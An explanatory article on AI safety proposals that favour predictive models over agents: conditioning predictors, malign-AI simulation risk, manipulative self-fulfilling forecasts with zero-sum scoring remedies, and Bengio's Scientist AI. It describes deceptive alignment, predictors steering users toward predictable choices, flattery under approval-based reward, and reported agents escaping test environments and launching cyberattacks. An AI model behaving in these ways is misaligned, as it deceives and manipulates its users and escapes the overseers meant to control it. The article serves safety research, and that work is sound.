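# Predictive models or general-purpose agents: usefulness, risk and restraint as AI capabilities grow

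## What predictive models, agents and specialised systems are

A predictive model, or predictor, is an AI system that assigns probabilities to observations or statements, such as that it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow or that the next word of a sentence is "blue". An agent chooses actions for their expected effects on a goal, such as winning a game or making a piece of software pass its tests. The best-known AI products combine the two. Their developers train a very large predictor of text, train it further to complete tasks, and then connect it to tools through which it can act. Some researchers think much of the danger of advanced AI comes from those later steps. They propose getting the benefits of AI from systems that only predict or that do one job, and not building general-purpose agents. Critics reply that agents are more useful and will displace such systems, or that a predictor strong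 enough to compete with agents would be more dangerous than a weaker model used to its full capability.

### Scope and action

Writers on this dispute often merge two distinctions, one about a system's scope and the other about whether it predicts or acts. A specialised (or narrow) system serves a single domain or task, while a general-purpose model can be used for most kinds of intellectual work. A predictor outputs probabilities, and its training does not select them for their effects. An agent outputs actions, which it chooses by their expected results.

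The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines an AI agent as a general-purpose AI that can make plans to achieve goals, which excludes a chess program. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook used a much broader definition, under which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists that definition alongside six others and treats generality as one of four properties that make up agency. The other three are autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment) and the complexity of the goals a system can pursue. The paper's ratings, on scales from 0 to 5, are a good reason to keep generality separate from the other three. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is rated more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 (3 against 2) but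 less general (1 against 3).

Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations:

| | Predicts | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialised** | a weather model | a chess program |
| **General-purpose** | a pretrained language model | a general coding agent |

AIFS ENS is a specialised weather model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put into daily operation on 1 July 2025. It produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time, and the spread among them shows how uncertain the weather is. ECMWF (2025) reports that it outperforms the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and runs more than ten times faster on about a thousandth of the energy. The older physics-based system is still useful because AIFS ENS works on a coarser grid (31 km against 9 km) and relies on physics-based methods for its starting conditions.

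A chess program chooses each move for its effect on the result of the game, and can do nothing else. AlphaGo is the same sort of system for Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo the lowest efficacy rating above zero because it can change only the position in a simulated game.

A pretrained language model, by contrast, has no single subject. Its task is to predict the next word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which the model should give "blue", "green" or "clear" a high probability and "refrigerator" a very low one. The same model has to do this for court judgments, proofs and recipes, and doing it well takes some command of each, so training on this one task produces a general system.

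A general coding agent takes a request in ordinary language, reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. Of the systems Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile, the closest is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a 2024 model that newer ones have long since overtaken. They rate it 3 for autonomy, efficacy and generality, and 4 for goal complexity.

Neither distinction cleanly separates safe systems from unsafe ones. In these ratings, Waymo's self-driving car scores 2 for generality, lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 4 for both autonomy and efficacy, since its mistakes happen on real roads. Predictors also affect the world, as when a storm forecast leads schools to close. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) accordingly describes systems that mainly predict, such as image classifiers, as having relatively low agency, which allows that they may have some.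 The weather model is still a predictor because it is scored in training only on whether the storm came, not on whether schools closed.

### Logarithmic loss and perplexity

A predictor learns from cases whose outcomes are already recorded. For each case, the model outputs probabilities, and a program compares them with what happened to compute a penalty, called the loss. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss. Developers of large models repeat this over enormous amounts of data.

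The choice of penalty determines what the model learns. Suppose the reward were the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.9 and announces p would then expect a reward of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. This is largest at p = 1, so the forecaster would do better by claiming that rain is certain than by reporting 0.9.

Logarithmic loss removes the incentive. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened:

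loss = −ln p

A forecast has a loss of 0 if it gave the outcome that occurred a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. We can compare two forecasts of rain, 0.5 and 0.9, when the true chance is 0.5 and when it is 0.9.

| Forecast of rain | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Expected loss, true chance 0.5 | Expected loss, true chance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | **0.69** | 0.69 |
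| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.20 | **0.33** |

In each world, the forecast that matches the true chance of rain has the lower expected loss. When the chance is 0.9, the bold forecast of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33, compared with 0.69 for the cautious forecast of 0.5. When the chance is 0.5, the bold forecast's expected loss is 1.20, because it incurs the large penalty for a dry day half the time. Overshooting also raises the expected loss, to 0.47 for a forecast of 0.99 when the true chance is 0.9.

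The result is general. If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, negative below it and positive above. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if only the honest forecast minimises the expected loss. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews a family of such rules. The weather model was trained with another of them, the continuous ranked probability score, which suits quantities such as temperature. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have since adopted the same approach for their own weather models.

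The word "strictly" is needed in that definition because some scores reward a dishonest forecast as much as an honest one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of a score that checks only whether the forecast fell on the right side of one half. An honest forecaster does as well as possible under it, but so does one who believes the probability is 0.6 and reports 0.99. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that logarithmic loss depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, and that the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

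All this applies to the average over the kind of data the model trains on. A real model only approaches the minimum, and the guarantee does not extend to unfamiliar material. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with simple models that predict a word from the few words before it. A model of this kind trained on Shakespeare is close to useless for predicting the *Wall Street Journal*.

For text, researchers usually convert the average loss into perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word:

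perplexity = exp(average of −ln p over all the words of a test text)

In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Because no probability exceeds 1, neither the loss on a token nor the average loss can be below 0, so perplexity cannot be below 1. It would equal 1 only if the model had given probability 1 to every token that came next. Perplexity can be read as a count of equally likely options. An average loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

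Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a language with three words, "red", "green" and "blue", and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a lower perplexity, 1.89, because four of the five words in the text are "red". On 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, they report a perplexity of 962 for a model that ignored context, 170 for one that used the preceding word, and 109 for one that used the preceding two.

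Some textbooks measure loss in bits, using logarithms to base 2, and calculate perplexity by raising 2 rather than *e* to the average loss. The result is the same. Lascarides, in lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, converts a loss of 6 bits into a perplexity of 64. In natural units the same loss is 4.16, and *e* raised to that power is also 64.

One proposal for restraining successor models would set a limit on perplexity, so the measure needs to be interpreted carefully. Perplexity depends on the test text as well as the model because, as Lascarides points out, some language is easier to predict. It can be compared only between models with identical vocabularies, and only if the test text was not in the training data. A model cannot reach the theoretical minimum of 1 on ordinary prose, because language has some inherent unpredictability, called its entropy, and no model's average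 loss on a long enough text can be lower than that. Lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on practical tasks but, as Jurafsky and Martin warn, does not guarantee it.

### From pretrained model to working agent

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of data, mostly text from the internet. It takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the collection of that data to a camera pointed at the world, with the model learning to predict what the camera will record. The paper adds that the training task does not determine what the finished model is. A model with low prediction error could be a loose collection of rules of thumb, a working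 model of the world, or even an agent with its own aims.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for the results of its outputs. The developer has the model attempt a task, scores the result (for example, by whether a program passes its tests or a human judge prefers the answer) and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. There is no recorded outcome to match, unlike in training with prediction loss, which measures how much probability the model assigned to the outcome that was recorded. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel trace the idea to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who describe it in the language of agents, as learning which action to take in which situation to maximise a numerical reward. Applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained predictor is one of the two usual ways of moving it toward action.

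The other is scaffolding, ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and carries out its outputs. The code gives the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model returns text that names a command, and the code runs the command, adds the result to the next prompt and calls the model again until the task is done or a limit is reached. AutoGPT, an early scaffold, chained calls to OpenAI's GPT-4 in this way. The model itself doesn't change, but the combined system can act, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that one underlying model may have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. Tests of the bare model may therefore be a poor guide to how the agent behaves. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that inferring an agent's behaviour from the model's answers to short hypothetical questions rests on a strong and unsupported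 assumption, because a model answering questions and an agent differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary.

Elicitation means drawing out capabilities a model already has, through prompting, further training or tools. Methods include asking the model to reason step by step, or sampling many answers and keeping the most common one. A poor result may therefore mean that the model lacks the capability or that the elicitation was weak. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends these methods partly because they make measurements of capability more reliable.

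A model generation is a step in a developer's line of general-purpose models, as when GPT-4 followed GPT-3.5, and a successor model is the next, more capable one. New generations are now less closely tied to new, larger rounds of pretraining. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026; passage reproduced in the blog post *AI Safety*, 2026). A developer can now release a markedly more capable model by improving one that is already pretrained, so anyone who wants to compare generations, or to forbid the next one, has to specify which kind of change counts.

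### The questions in dispute

It is unclear whether predictors or specialised systems can replace general agents. A prediction of the code a good engineer would write might be nearly as useful as an agent that writes and tests it, or people might have to put too much effort into turning predictions into action.

If risk grows faster than usefulness from one generation of models to the next, it is better to get everything possible out of today's model than to wait for a stronger one and use it only for prediction. Waiting may be worth it if usefulness grows faster.

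And could developers agree to forgo successors, when each of them would gain by building one while the others held back?

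## Asking a general predictor the right questions instead of building an agent

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues ask how people could safely use a very capable predictor whose internal knowledge nobody can read. They propose having it predict the work of human experts. A user who wants research on AI safety would give the model evidence of a setting where capable people are doing that research, then read what it predicts they would write. Nobody has to build an agent that pursues the research as a goal. Safety research is their running example, but they intend the method for any comparably hard task. They consider it the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of large language models.

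### Conditioning on observations

In the camera comparison, a language model's "cameras" are the whole process that turns events into web pages and then, through the developer's scraping and filtering, into training text. Most of the world never appears in that text, so the model has to estimate the unobserved facts, which are called hidden states.

Given an observation, the model works backward to the states of the world that probably produced it, then forward to what its cameras would show next. In symbols, with *s* standing for a possible state of the world:

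P(next observation | evidence) = sum over all *s* of P(next observation | *s*) × P(*s* | evidence)

Bayes' rule makes P(*s* | evidence) proportional to P(evidence | *s*) × P(*s*). A state *s* is therefore more probable given the evidence if it was likely to begin with and likely to produce that evidence. A real network can only approximate this calculation.

Prompting a language model is one way to supply the evidence. It amounts to telling the model that a piece of text exists and asking what is likely to accompany it. Evidence about a later time can also bear on an earlier one. For example, news that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure is there today. If a user tells the model that a researcher has started a project and asks what the result will be after a year, the model has to estimate the work done in that year.

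What the model infers from evidence depends on what it already knows, so the evidence has to be chosen carefully. For example, a model might learn that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If it has little information about him, it might infer that he wanted to be near his family, but if it has data showing that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that there had been an earthquake.

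They also tried the method on GPT-3.5. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution, which is a fair prediction of what a document with that title would contain. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation that works on the problem, the model wrote a text presented as a full solution. They concede that this was a prediction of an article in which the problem is said to be solved, and that they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt.

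Users could narrow the possibilities further by adding endorsements from known researchers or news coverage of the result, and developers could help by labeling every training document with its date and web address. Dates matter because a user may want research from 2050, but a model trained only on past text may predict a present-day document falsely dated 2050. In the paper's informal tests, a GPT-3.5 model often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Training on documents in chronological order might help, since the model would always be predicting text written later than anything it had seen.

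Hubinger and colleagues call these conditions observation conditionals because they all concern observations. A user can tell the model that a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not that the diamond is really there. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the lens, an accurate predictor will still forecast a picture of a diamond. The model may represent the theft internally, but its output describes only the picture. Paul Christiano and colleagues named the task of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge", and Hubinger and colleagues assume it is unsolved.

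This rules out using a predictor to compare plans by their forecast results and carry out the best one. The plan forecast to show the most happy people on camera may be one that fakes the footage. The authors still see some value in forecasts of bad outcomes. If the model forecasts ruin after the release of a new AI system, developers have good reason not to release it. A forecast that all will be well is much weaker evidence, because a system that had taken control could keep the cameras showing a pleasant world.

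### Why prediction may be an easier goal to train

This approach works only if training produces a model that really does predict. The authors worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model has a long-term goal of its own and predicts well during training only because that leads its developers to deploy it. The authors argue that this is less likely with prediction than with other training goals.

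Their main reason is simplicity. Any capable model needs a detailed model of the world. A model that has truly learned to satisfy human preferences also needs a specification of those preferences, which is long and complicated even given a perfect model of the world. A deceptive model needs only a short goal of its own, and can work out during training what its developers reward. If training favours simpler models, it may therefore favour the deceptive one. Prediction removes much of this advantage, because "minimise the prediction loss" is also a short goal to specify once the model of the world is in place.

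The second reason is that training scores each prediction separately, so a model gains nothing by making a worse prediction now to get a better result later. Deception is useful only to a model with goals that depend on later results. Predicting text also gives a model little need, early on, to represent its own position as an AI in training, which it would have to do to deceive.

However, the goal is slightly longer than the formula for the loss, because the model must also represent which cameras it is predicting. The simplest way to do that may be to consider every process that could have generated its data. One such process is a simulation run by a future AI, which could steer the model's predictions by changing what happens in the simulation. The authors call this anthropic capture. They doubt that any choice of prompt can prevent it, and expect that ruling it out will take tools for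 inspecting the model's internal workings. A model also has to represent long-term planning to predict people, and later training could make use of that ability. The authors claim only that training a predictor is the easiest version of the problem they know of, and they support this with theoretical argument, without an experiment that compares training goals.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

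Even a model that only predicts can give dangerous answers. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. As AI systems improve, exceptionally strong research will likewise almost certainly come from AI. Hubinger and colleagues found an early sign of this when a GPT-3.5 model finished an article on the future of AI with the statement that an AI had written it, though they note that the model's fine-tuning may have contributed.

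If the likeliest author of a brilliant safety paper is a malign AI that wants to manipulate its readers, an accurate predictor will write what that AI would write. Some illustrative numbers show how easily this could happen. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1% to a malign AI that would surely produce the requested text, and 0.1% to people producing it. Once the user conditions on the text existing, only these two explanations remain:

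P(AI author | text) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 0.91

The model gave such an AI only a 1% chance of existing, yet about 91% of its answers would be imitations of one.

Asking for more makes this worse because it means conditioning on something less likely. There are many ways for people to write a useful paper within a year, and very few for them to solve the whole problem in that time. Each extra demand eliminates worlds in which people delivered the work, but not worlds in which a capable AI did. With the probability of the AI held at 1%, the result depends on the request as follows:

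| Probability that people produce the text | Probability that the author is the AI |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The two explanations are equally likely when the request is as improbable as the AI itself, assuming the AI would be certain to make the requested condition appear. The paper argues that a superintelligent AI could work out what people would condition on and arrange for it to appear. If it would do so only one time in ten, the 91% in the example would fall to 50%.

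A predictor's answers can be harmful even if it is not superintelligent. The paper compares such a predictor to a human researcher doing their best to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, whose advice nobody should follow. It also acknowledges that, without some remedy, the method works only in worlds where misaligned AI was unlikely anyway, and not in those where people need help.

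Several proposed remedies try to make human authorship more likely. A user could ask the model to predict what people would write after a disaster at the chip factories, a long slump in AI research, or even a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. Such conditions make it less likely that someone later builds a malign AI in the predicted world, but they cannot rule out one that already exists, which could also fake the evidence of the disaster. Adding a disaster also makes the whole scenario less likely. If the disaster has a probability of 5%, and people would then produce the text 1% of the time, the combined probability is 0.05%, far below the 1% for the AI.

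Training only on older data would lower the probability the model assigns to a malign AI already existing, but would discard much of the available data. Removing AI-written text from the training data might teach the model that its cameras never record an AI's output, but a malign AI could still get people to write what it wants. Users could also split a problem into many modest requests and run them separately, but they could not feed the results of one run into the next. People are less likely to produce a year's worth of research overnight than over a year, so the model would find an AI author more probable. The risk also grows with the number of runs. If each run has an independent 1% chance of predicting an AI author, the chance of at least one among 100 runs is 63%.

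The simplest remedy is to ask for less. One proposal is to list requests from most to least likely, measure how the quality of the answers changes down the list, and stop where it no longer improves. Going further adds risk without producing better answers.

### How much to ask for

Asking for too little has its own cost. James Lucassen and colleagues, in *Strategy for Conditioning Generative Models*, weigh three risks against one another:

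- Timeout risk is the risk that cautious users achieve too little before somebody else's AI causes a catastrophe.
- Simulation risk is the risk that they ask for too much and the model predicts a manipulative AI.
- Non-simulation downside risk covers the other ways in which the project itself could cause a catastrophe, for instance because the supposed predictor is a deceptive agent or because the predicted people write something harmful.

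A more ambitious request lowers timeout risk but raises simulation risk. Lucassen and colleagues judged simulation risk to be "currently very low" and recommended accepting more of it where that would reduce a more likely kind of failure. They wrote this before the 2023 paper, which predicts that simulation risk will grow as AI systems improve and produce more of the text on the internet. Their judgement would therefore need revising for each new model.

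The three-risk model also explains why predicting success could be better than hoping for it. Suppose a long international pause in AI development has a 5% chance of happening, and the predictor initially assigns a 0.1% chance to a malign AI writing the text it predicts. Someone who hopes for the pause will be disappointed 95% of the time. Someone who conditions the predictor on the pause, and reads the safety research people would do during it, gets text written by an AI only about 2% of the time (0.001 / 0.051). The predicted researchers only have to find an answer, since the model's users can carry it out. This comparison leaves out the chance that the prediction is wrong.

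Even with carefully chosen requests, the method has a limit, which Hubinger and colleagues put at what some group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, such as five years. An accurate predictor would have to attribute work beyond that level to an AI, because no humans could have produced it. The limit is still higher than for a model trained to imitate particular people, because a predictor can extrapolate to researchers better than any in its data. Hubinger and colleagues hope that the first models able to transform the world will fall below this limit, and that their work will help make the next ones safe. A more modest use would be to predict the work of an ordinary researcher who is always well rested and having a good day.

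The method must be competitive as well as safe, because developers who find it too hard to build or too weak will use something else. The paper therefore applies two tests. Implementation competitiveness is how much harder the system is to build than the alternatives, and performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do what the alternatives do.

They argued in January 2023 that the most capable models were already predictors, because pretraining used the vast majority of the computing power and fine-tuning seemed mainly to direct existing abilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in 2026 that a growing share of improvement comes from training done after pretraining, which weakens this argument. If that later training turns a predictor into something else, anyone using this method would have to forgo the training or change it substantially.

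The authors expect a predictor to perform about as well as an agent up to the limit of human ability, because the person it predicts can also make plans. They are less confident about long chains of written reasoning. A model reasons best when it divides a problem into parts that suit its own strengths, but if it is predicting a human, it will divide the problem as a human would. Specifying a reasoner with an AI's strengths would make the model more likely to predict text written by an AI. They call this a serious problem and offer only partial solutions.

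They also worry that other users will write careless prompts, since trying one on an existing model costs almost nothing, while training a rival model is expensive. Even an employee of a responsible laboratory might ask for stock prices in the year they plan to retire, and get an answer influenced by whatever AI the model predicts will exist by then.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

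A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. If investors trust a model that predicts a fall in a stock's price, they will sell, and the price will fall. A forecast of a rise might have come true in the same way. Forecasts that remain accurate after people react to them are called fixed points, and when there are several, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the model should give. Historical data don't help, because the model's outputs had no effect on them. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, a forerunner of the 2023 paper, already included a section on avoiding fixed points. In the discussion below it, its author warned that fixed points create "world-ending optimization pressures". He added that avoiding them means the model can never simulate itself, which makes it harder to ask for future research without a malicious AI becoming the most likely source.

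Under logarithmic loss, even an honest forecaster expects a smaller penalty on a near-certain event than on a coin toss. A model that could influence an event could therefore lower its expected loss by making the event more predictable. In the extreme case, it could do this by killing people, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Rubi Hudson, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, lists several ways a model could come to exploit its influence without any developer intending it. The model might search among candidate predictions for the one with the best expected score. Competition between models might favour those whose forecasts come true, regardless of why. Or a model trained on historical data might generalise badly once its forecasts start to have effects.

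A forecast affects the world through what people do in response. Hudson's remedy is therefore for the user to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response and then pick the response with the best predicted outcome. This removes the original problem but creates another, because only the forecast for the chosen response can be checked.

Hudson takes an example from Othman and Sandholm that shows what can go wrong. Action A leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5, and action B with probability 0.25. The user takes whichever action has the better forecast.

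| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Predictor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 (honest) | A | 0.69 |
| 0.2 (false) | 0.25 (honest) | B | 0.56 |

The predictor gives the better action a falsely poor forecast, so the user takes the more predictable one and that forecast is never tested. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this for a single predictor if the user always takes the best-looking action. Symmetric rules treat all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify in advance which ones are good. Rewarding the predictor in proportion to how good the outcome is would avoid the problem, but someone would then have to specify which outcomes are good in advance, which is one of the hardest parts of making AI safe.

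Hudson's solution is to use two predictors and score each by how much better it does than the other. Where they disagree about an action, the user believes the more favourable forecast. Suppose the first predictor again gives A a probability of 0.2 while the second honestly gives 0.5. The user takes A, the expected losses are 0.92 and 0.69, and the dishonest predictor does 0.22 worse. Exaggerating also fails, because if the first predictor gives B a 0.9 chance of success, the user takes B and the expected losses are 1.75 and 0.56. Steering the user toward an action that is easier to predict doesn't help either, because it reduces both predictors' losses equally and leaves the difference unchanged.

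The arrangement is zero-sum because one predictor's gain is always the other's loss. Hudson proves that when two or more predictors know the true probabilities, the user takes the best action in every equilibrium, and all the predictors forecast its results honestly. An equilibrium is a set of forecasts in which no predictor could improve its score by changing only its own forecast. Hudson also proves that the only symmetric rules that can achieve this are zero-sum. This suggests that this kind of honesty is unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to train for it deliberately.

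The remedy works only if the user describes the actions in enough detail. Someone who asks about restaurants but not about dishes leaves the predictors free to influence the choice of dish. This detail can make the number of options enormous, but the user can narrow them down by repeatedly dividing them in half and asking which half is better, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million options. The predictors have no incentive to lie about actions the user rejects, but they have only a limited incentive to be accurate about them. If the user sometimes picks at random among the acceptable actions, honest forecasting becomes the predictors' best policy for all of those actions.

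Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately rewarded the models during training for influencing the simulated user's choice. Models trained without the zero-sum score became the most accurate about the actions the user took, because they steered the user toward predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy and the user's results both kept rising. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two differing predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it.

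These results come from a toy problem, and the main theorem assumes that all the predictors have the same information. A predictor that is much better than its rival at forecasting the outcome of a particular action again gains by steering the user toward that action. Hudson suggests next studying predictors with different information and more realistic environments. The scoring rule also does not solve the diamond problem, since two honest forecasts of what a camera will show can both fail to reveal the theft.

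### The agenda since 2023

A little over a year after the 2023 paper, Hudson reported that reactions had been mostly positive, but that there had been little discussion and the ideas had largely failed to catch on. Even its authors had mostly moved on to other subjects. Hudson blamed this partly on the paper's length and partly on its attempt to introduce predictive models while also proposing a particular way of conditioning them. Predictive models can be used without that kind of conditioning. People could draw up plans themselves, have a model predict the results and then judge those results, without asking about a world after a nuclear war.

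Hudson thought the arguments for the work were as strong as ever, and that the greatest risk was a leading developer turning its best predictor into an agent instead. Some readers doubted the safety proposal, partly because it could mean waiting for stronger and more dangerous models.

Hubinger later turned to deliberately creating examples of AI failures on which researchers can test their safeguards. He described this work in a December 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. He and his colleagues at Anthropic were also responsible for checking whether the company's safety evaluations and precautions were adequate, and reported to its board as part of the release process for Claude 3. *Joint Scoring Rules* appeared at the end of December 2024 and continued the agenda's work on self-fulfilling predictions.

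In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that, as a safeguard, consult a predicted outcome before they act. They used seven models in two test environments. Relying more heavily on predictions did not steadily improve safety, and it could reduce the number of tasks the agents completed. It also used substantially more computing power. Some of the safety gains persisted even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so accurate foresight cannot have been their only source. The results are more relevant to Hudson's suggestion that people choose plans by their predicted results than to the 2023 strategy's use of predictions of human researchers, which the study did not test. The predictions of safety became much less reliable the further ahead they went, which is a problem for choosing plans that way.

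## Training a predictor that has no goals of its own

Hubinger and colleagues describe a predictor that forecasts what people would write or what a camera would show. Its users cannot ask it directly whether the text is true or the diamond is in the vault. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, proposes training a predictor to answer that kind of question. He and his co-authors described the idea, which they called the Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* in February 2025. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal that June, is developing it. The fullest account of the design is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which LawZero released in July. The paper consists of definitions, proofs and informal arguments, and reports no experiments.

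The design responds to what Bengio thinks is wrong with ordinary training. In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped their test environments and launched cyberattacks in several incidents, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traced such behaviour to both main stages of training. Models first learn to imitate text written by people pursuing goals, and they pick up patterns of goal-seeking along with the facts. Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded behaviour more likely. When the reward is human approval, flattery often scores better than the truth. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so a system that is good at finding ways to reach its goal may come to seek them too. Bengio and colleagues call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in what the system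 says.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's earlier, non-technical overview, divides agency into three parts: the actions open to a system, its goal-directedness and its intelligence. LawZero wants a system with a great deal of intelligence, few available actions and little goal-directedness. It defines a system as goal-directed if the system prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed, but a classifier trained with logarithmic loss is not, unless mistakes about one class count double.

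### Separating claims from facts

The Scientist AI design has three stages. Suppose an anonymous user of an internet forum wrote in 2025, "Anyone can open the dam's gates online without a password." An ordinary language model would learn to produce sentences like this. In the Scientist AI, a program first rewrites the sentence as a record that an anonymous user of that forum wrote those words in 2025. The record is true whether or not the gates are secure.

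The authors call this rewriting contextualization and a record of this kind a communication act. They reserve plain factual statements for direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, proven results, and hypotheses whose truth the predictor has to estimate. Everything else, including scientific theories, becomes a communication act by default, so the predictor does not have to treat the current consensus as true.

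Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the benefit by imagining an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on that text would tend to repeat the claim, and each extra copy would make the problem harder to fix. After contextualization, the model can treat the copies as evidence about the people who make the claim, without having to change its estimate of the Earth's shape.

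Some sentences have no agreed truth value. Bengio and colleagues would record "torture is wrong" as something a named person said, which philosophers of every school can accept. They don't promise convergence on moral truth. They list requirements for a program that would rewrite sentences this way, but they don't offer a finished one. Mistakes in the rewriting could be serious, because a falsehood recorded as a measurement would count as an observation.

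### Estimating whether a claim is true

In the second stage, LawZero would train a predictor, Q, on these records. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is what a perfect reasoner would believe after starting from a given set of probabilities, the prior P₀, and taking account of all *n* records in the dataset Dₙ:

Pₙ(statement) = P₀(statement | Dₙ)

The prior covers possible causal models, which are programs that specify what causes what, and it favours shorter ones. The paper calls a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and never on the effects the answers would have. An honest predictor can still make mistakes, because the posterior can be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad.

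If a user asks whether anyone can open the gates, the predictor can answer at once from a single pass through its network. It can also use the explainer, a second trained component that proposes intermediate statements. Suppose the explainer proposes "The user has worked at the dam". The predictor gives this a probability of 0.3. It puts the probability that the claim about the gates is true at 0.8 if the user has worked there, and at 0.1 otherwise. The combined answer is:

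0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

In practice, the system would sample several sets of statements and average the results. People could read the statements as an explanation of the answer. The explainer needn't be trustworthy, since it only suggests what to consider and the predictor assigns all the probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to a proof system in which a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover.

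One objection is that the predictor would rarely see plain factual statements outside mathematics and science, and so might never learn what they mean. A proposed training rule is meant to prevent this. Whenever a record shows that someone made a claim, the explainer must include the claim itself among the possible explanations. For example, if a user wrote that the gates are open to anyone, the claim may be true, or the user may have been joking. If true, the claim may also help explain an inspection report and a news story about a break-in. Training therefore has to assign the claim a probability that fits all three records.

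This does not fully solve the diamond problem. Inside the network, "Anyone can open the gates" might mean "a well-informed person would say that anyone can open the gates", and the two readings fit nearly all the same records. The paper expects the network to learn the plain reading, because the same words recur in measurements, translations, contradictions and arguments, and a second meaning that fitted all of these would need a longer description. It treats this as an assumption to test, for example with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a claim or a fact. It also concedes that a network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which the explainer would never reveal.

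They argue that confident falsehoods should become very rare with enough computing power. A typical failure would be giving a statement more than 95% probability when the posterior gives it less than 90%. The proof is short because it assumes that the predictor converges on the posterior for the questions people actually ask. Whether real training achieves this is an open empirical question.

### Deciding what to release

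In the third stage, ordinary code decides whether to release the answer of 0.31. This code, the scaffold, first has to allow for the effect of the announcement itself. The predictor learns to answer questions of the form "What would the probability be if the system announced *q*?" The scaffold then looks for a value that would still be right after its release:

*q* = Q(statement | the system announces *q*)

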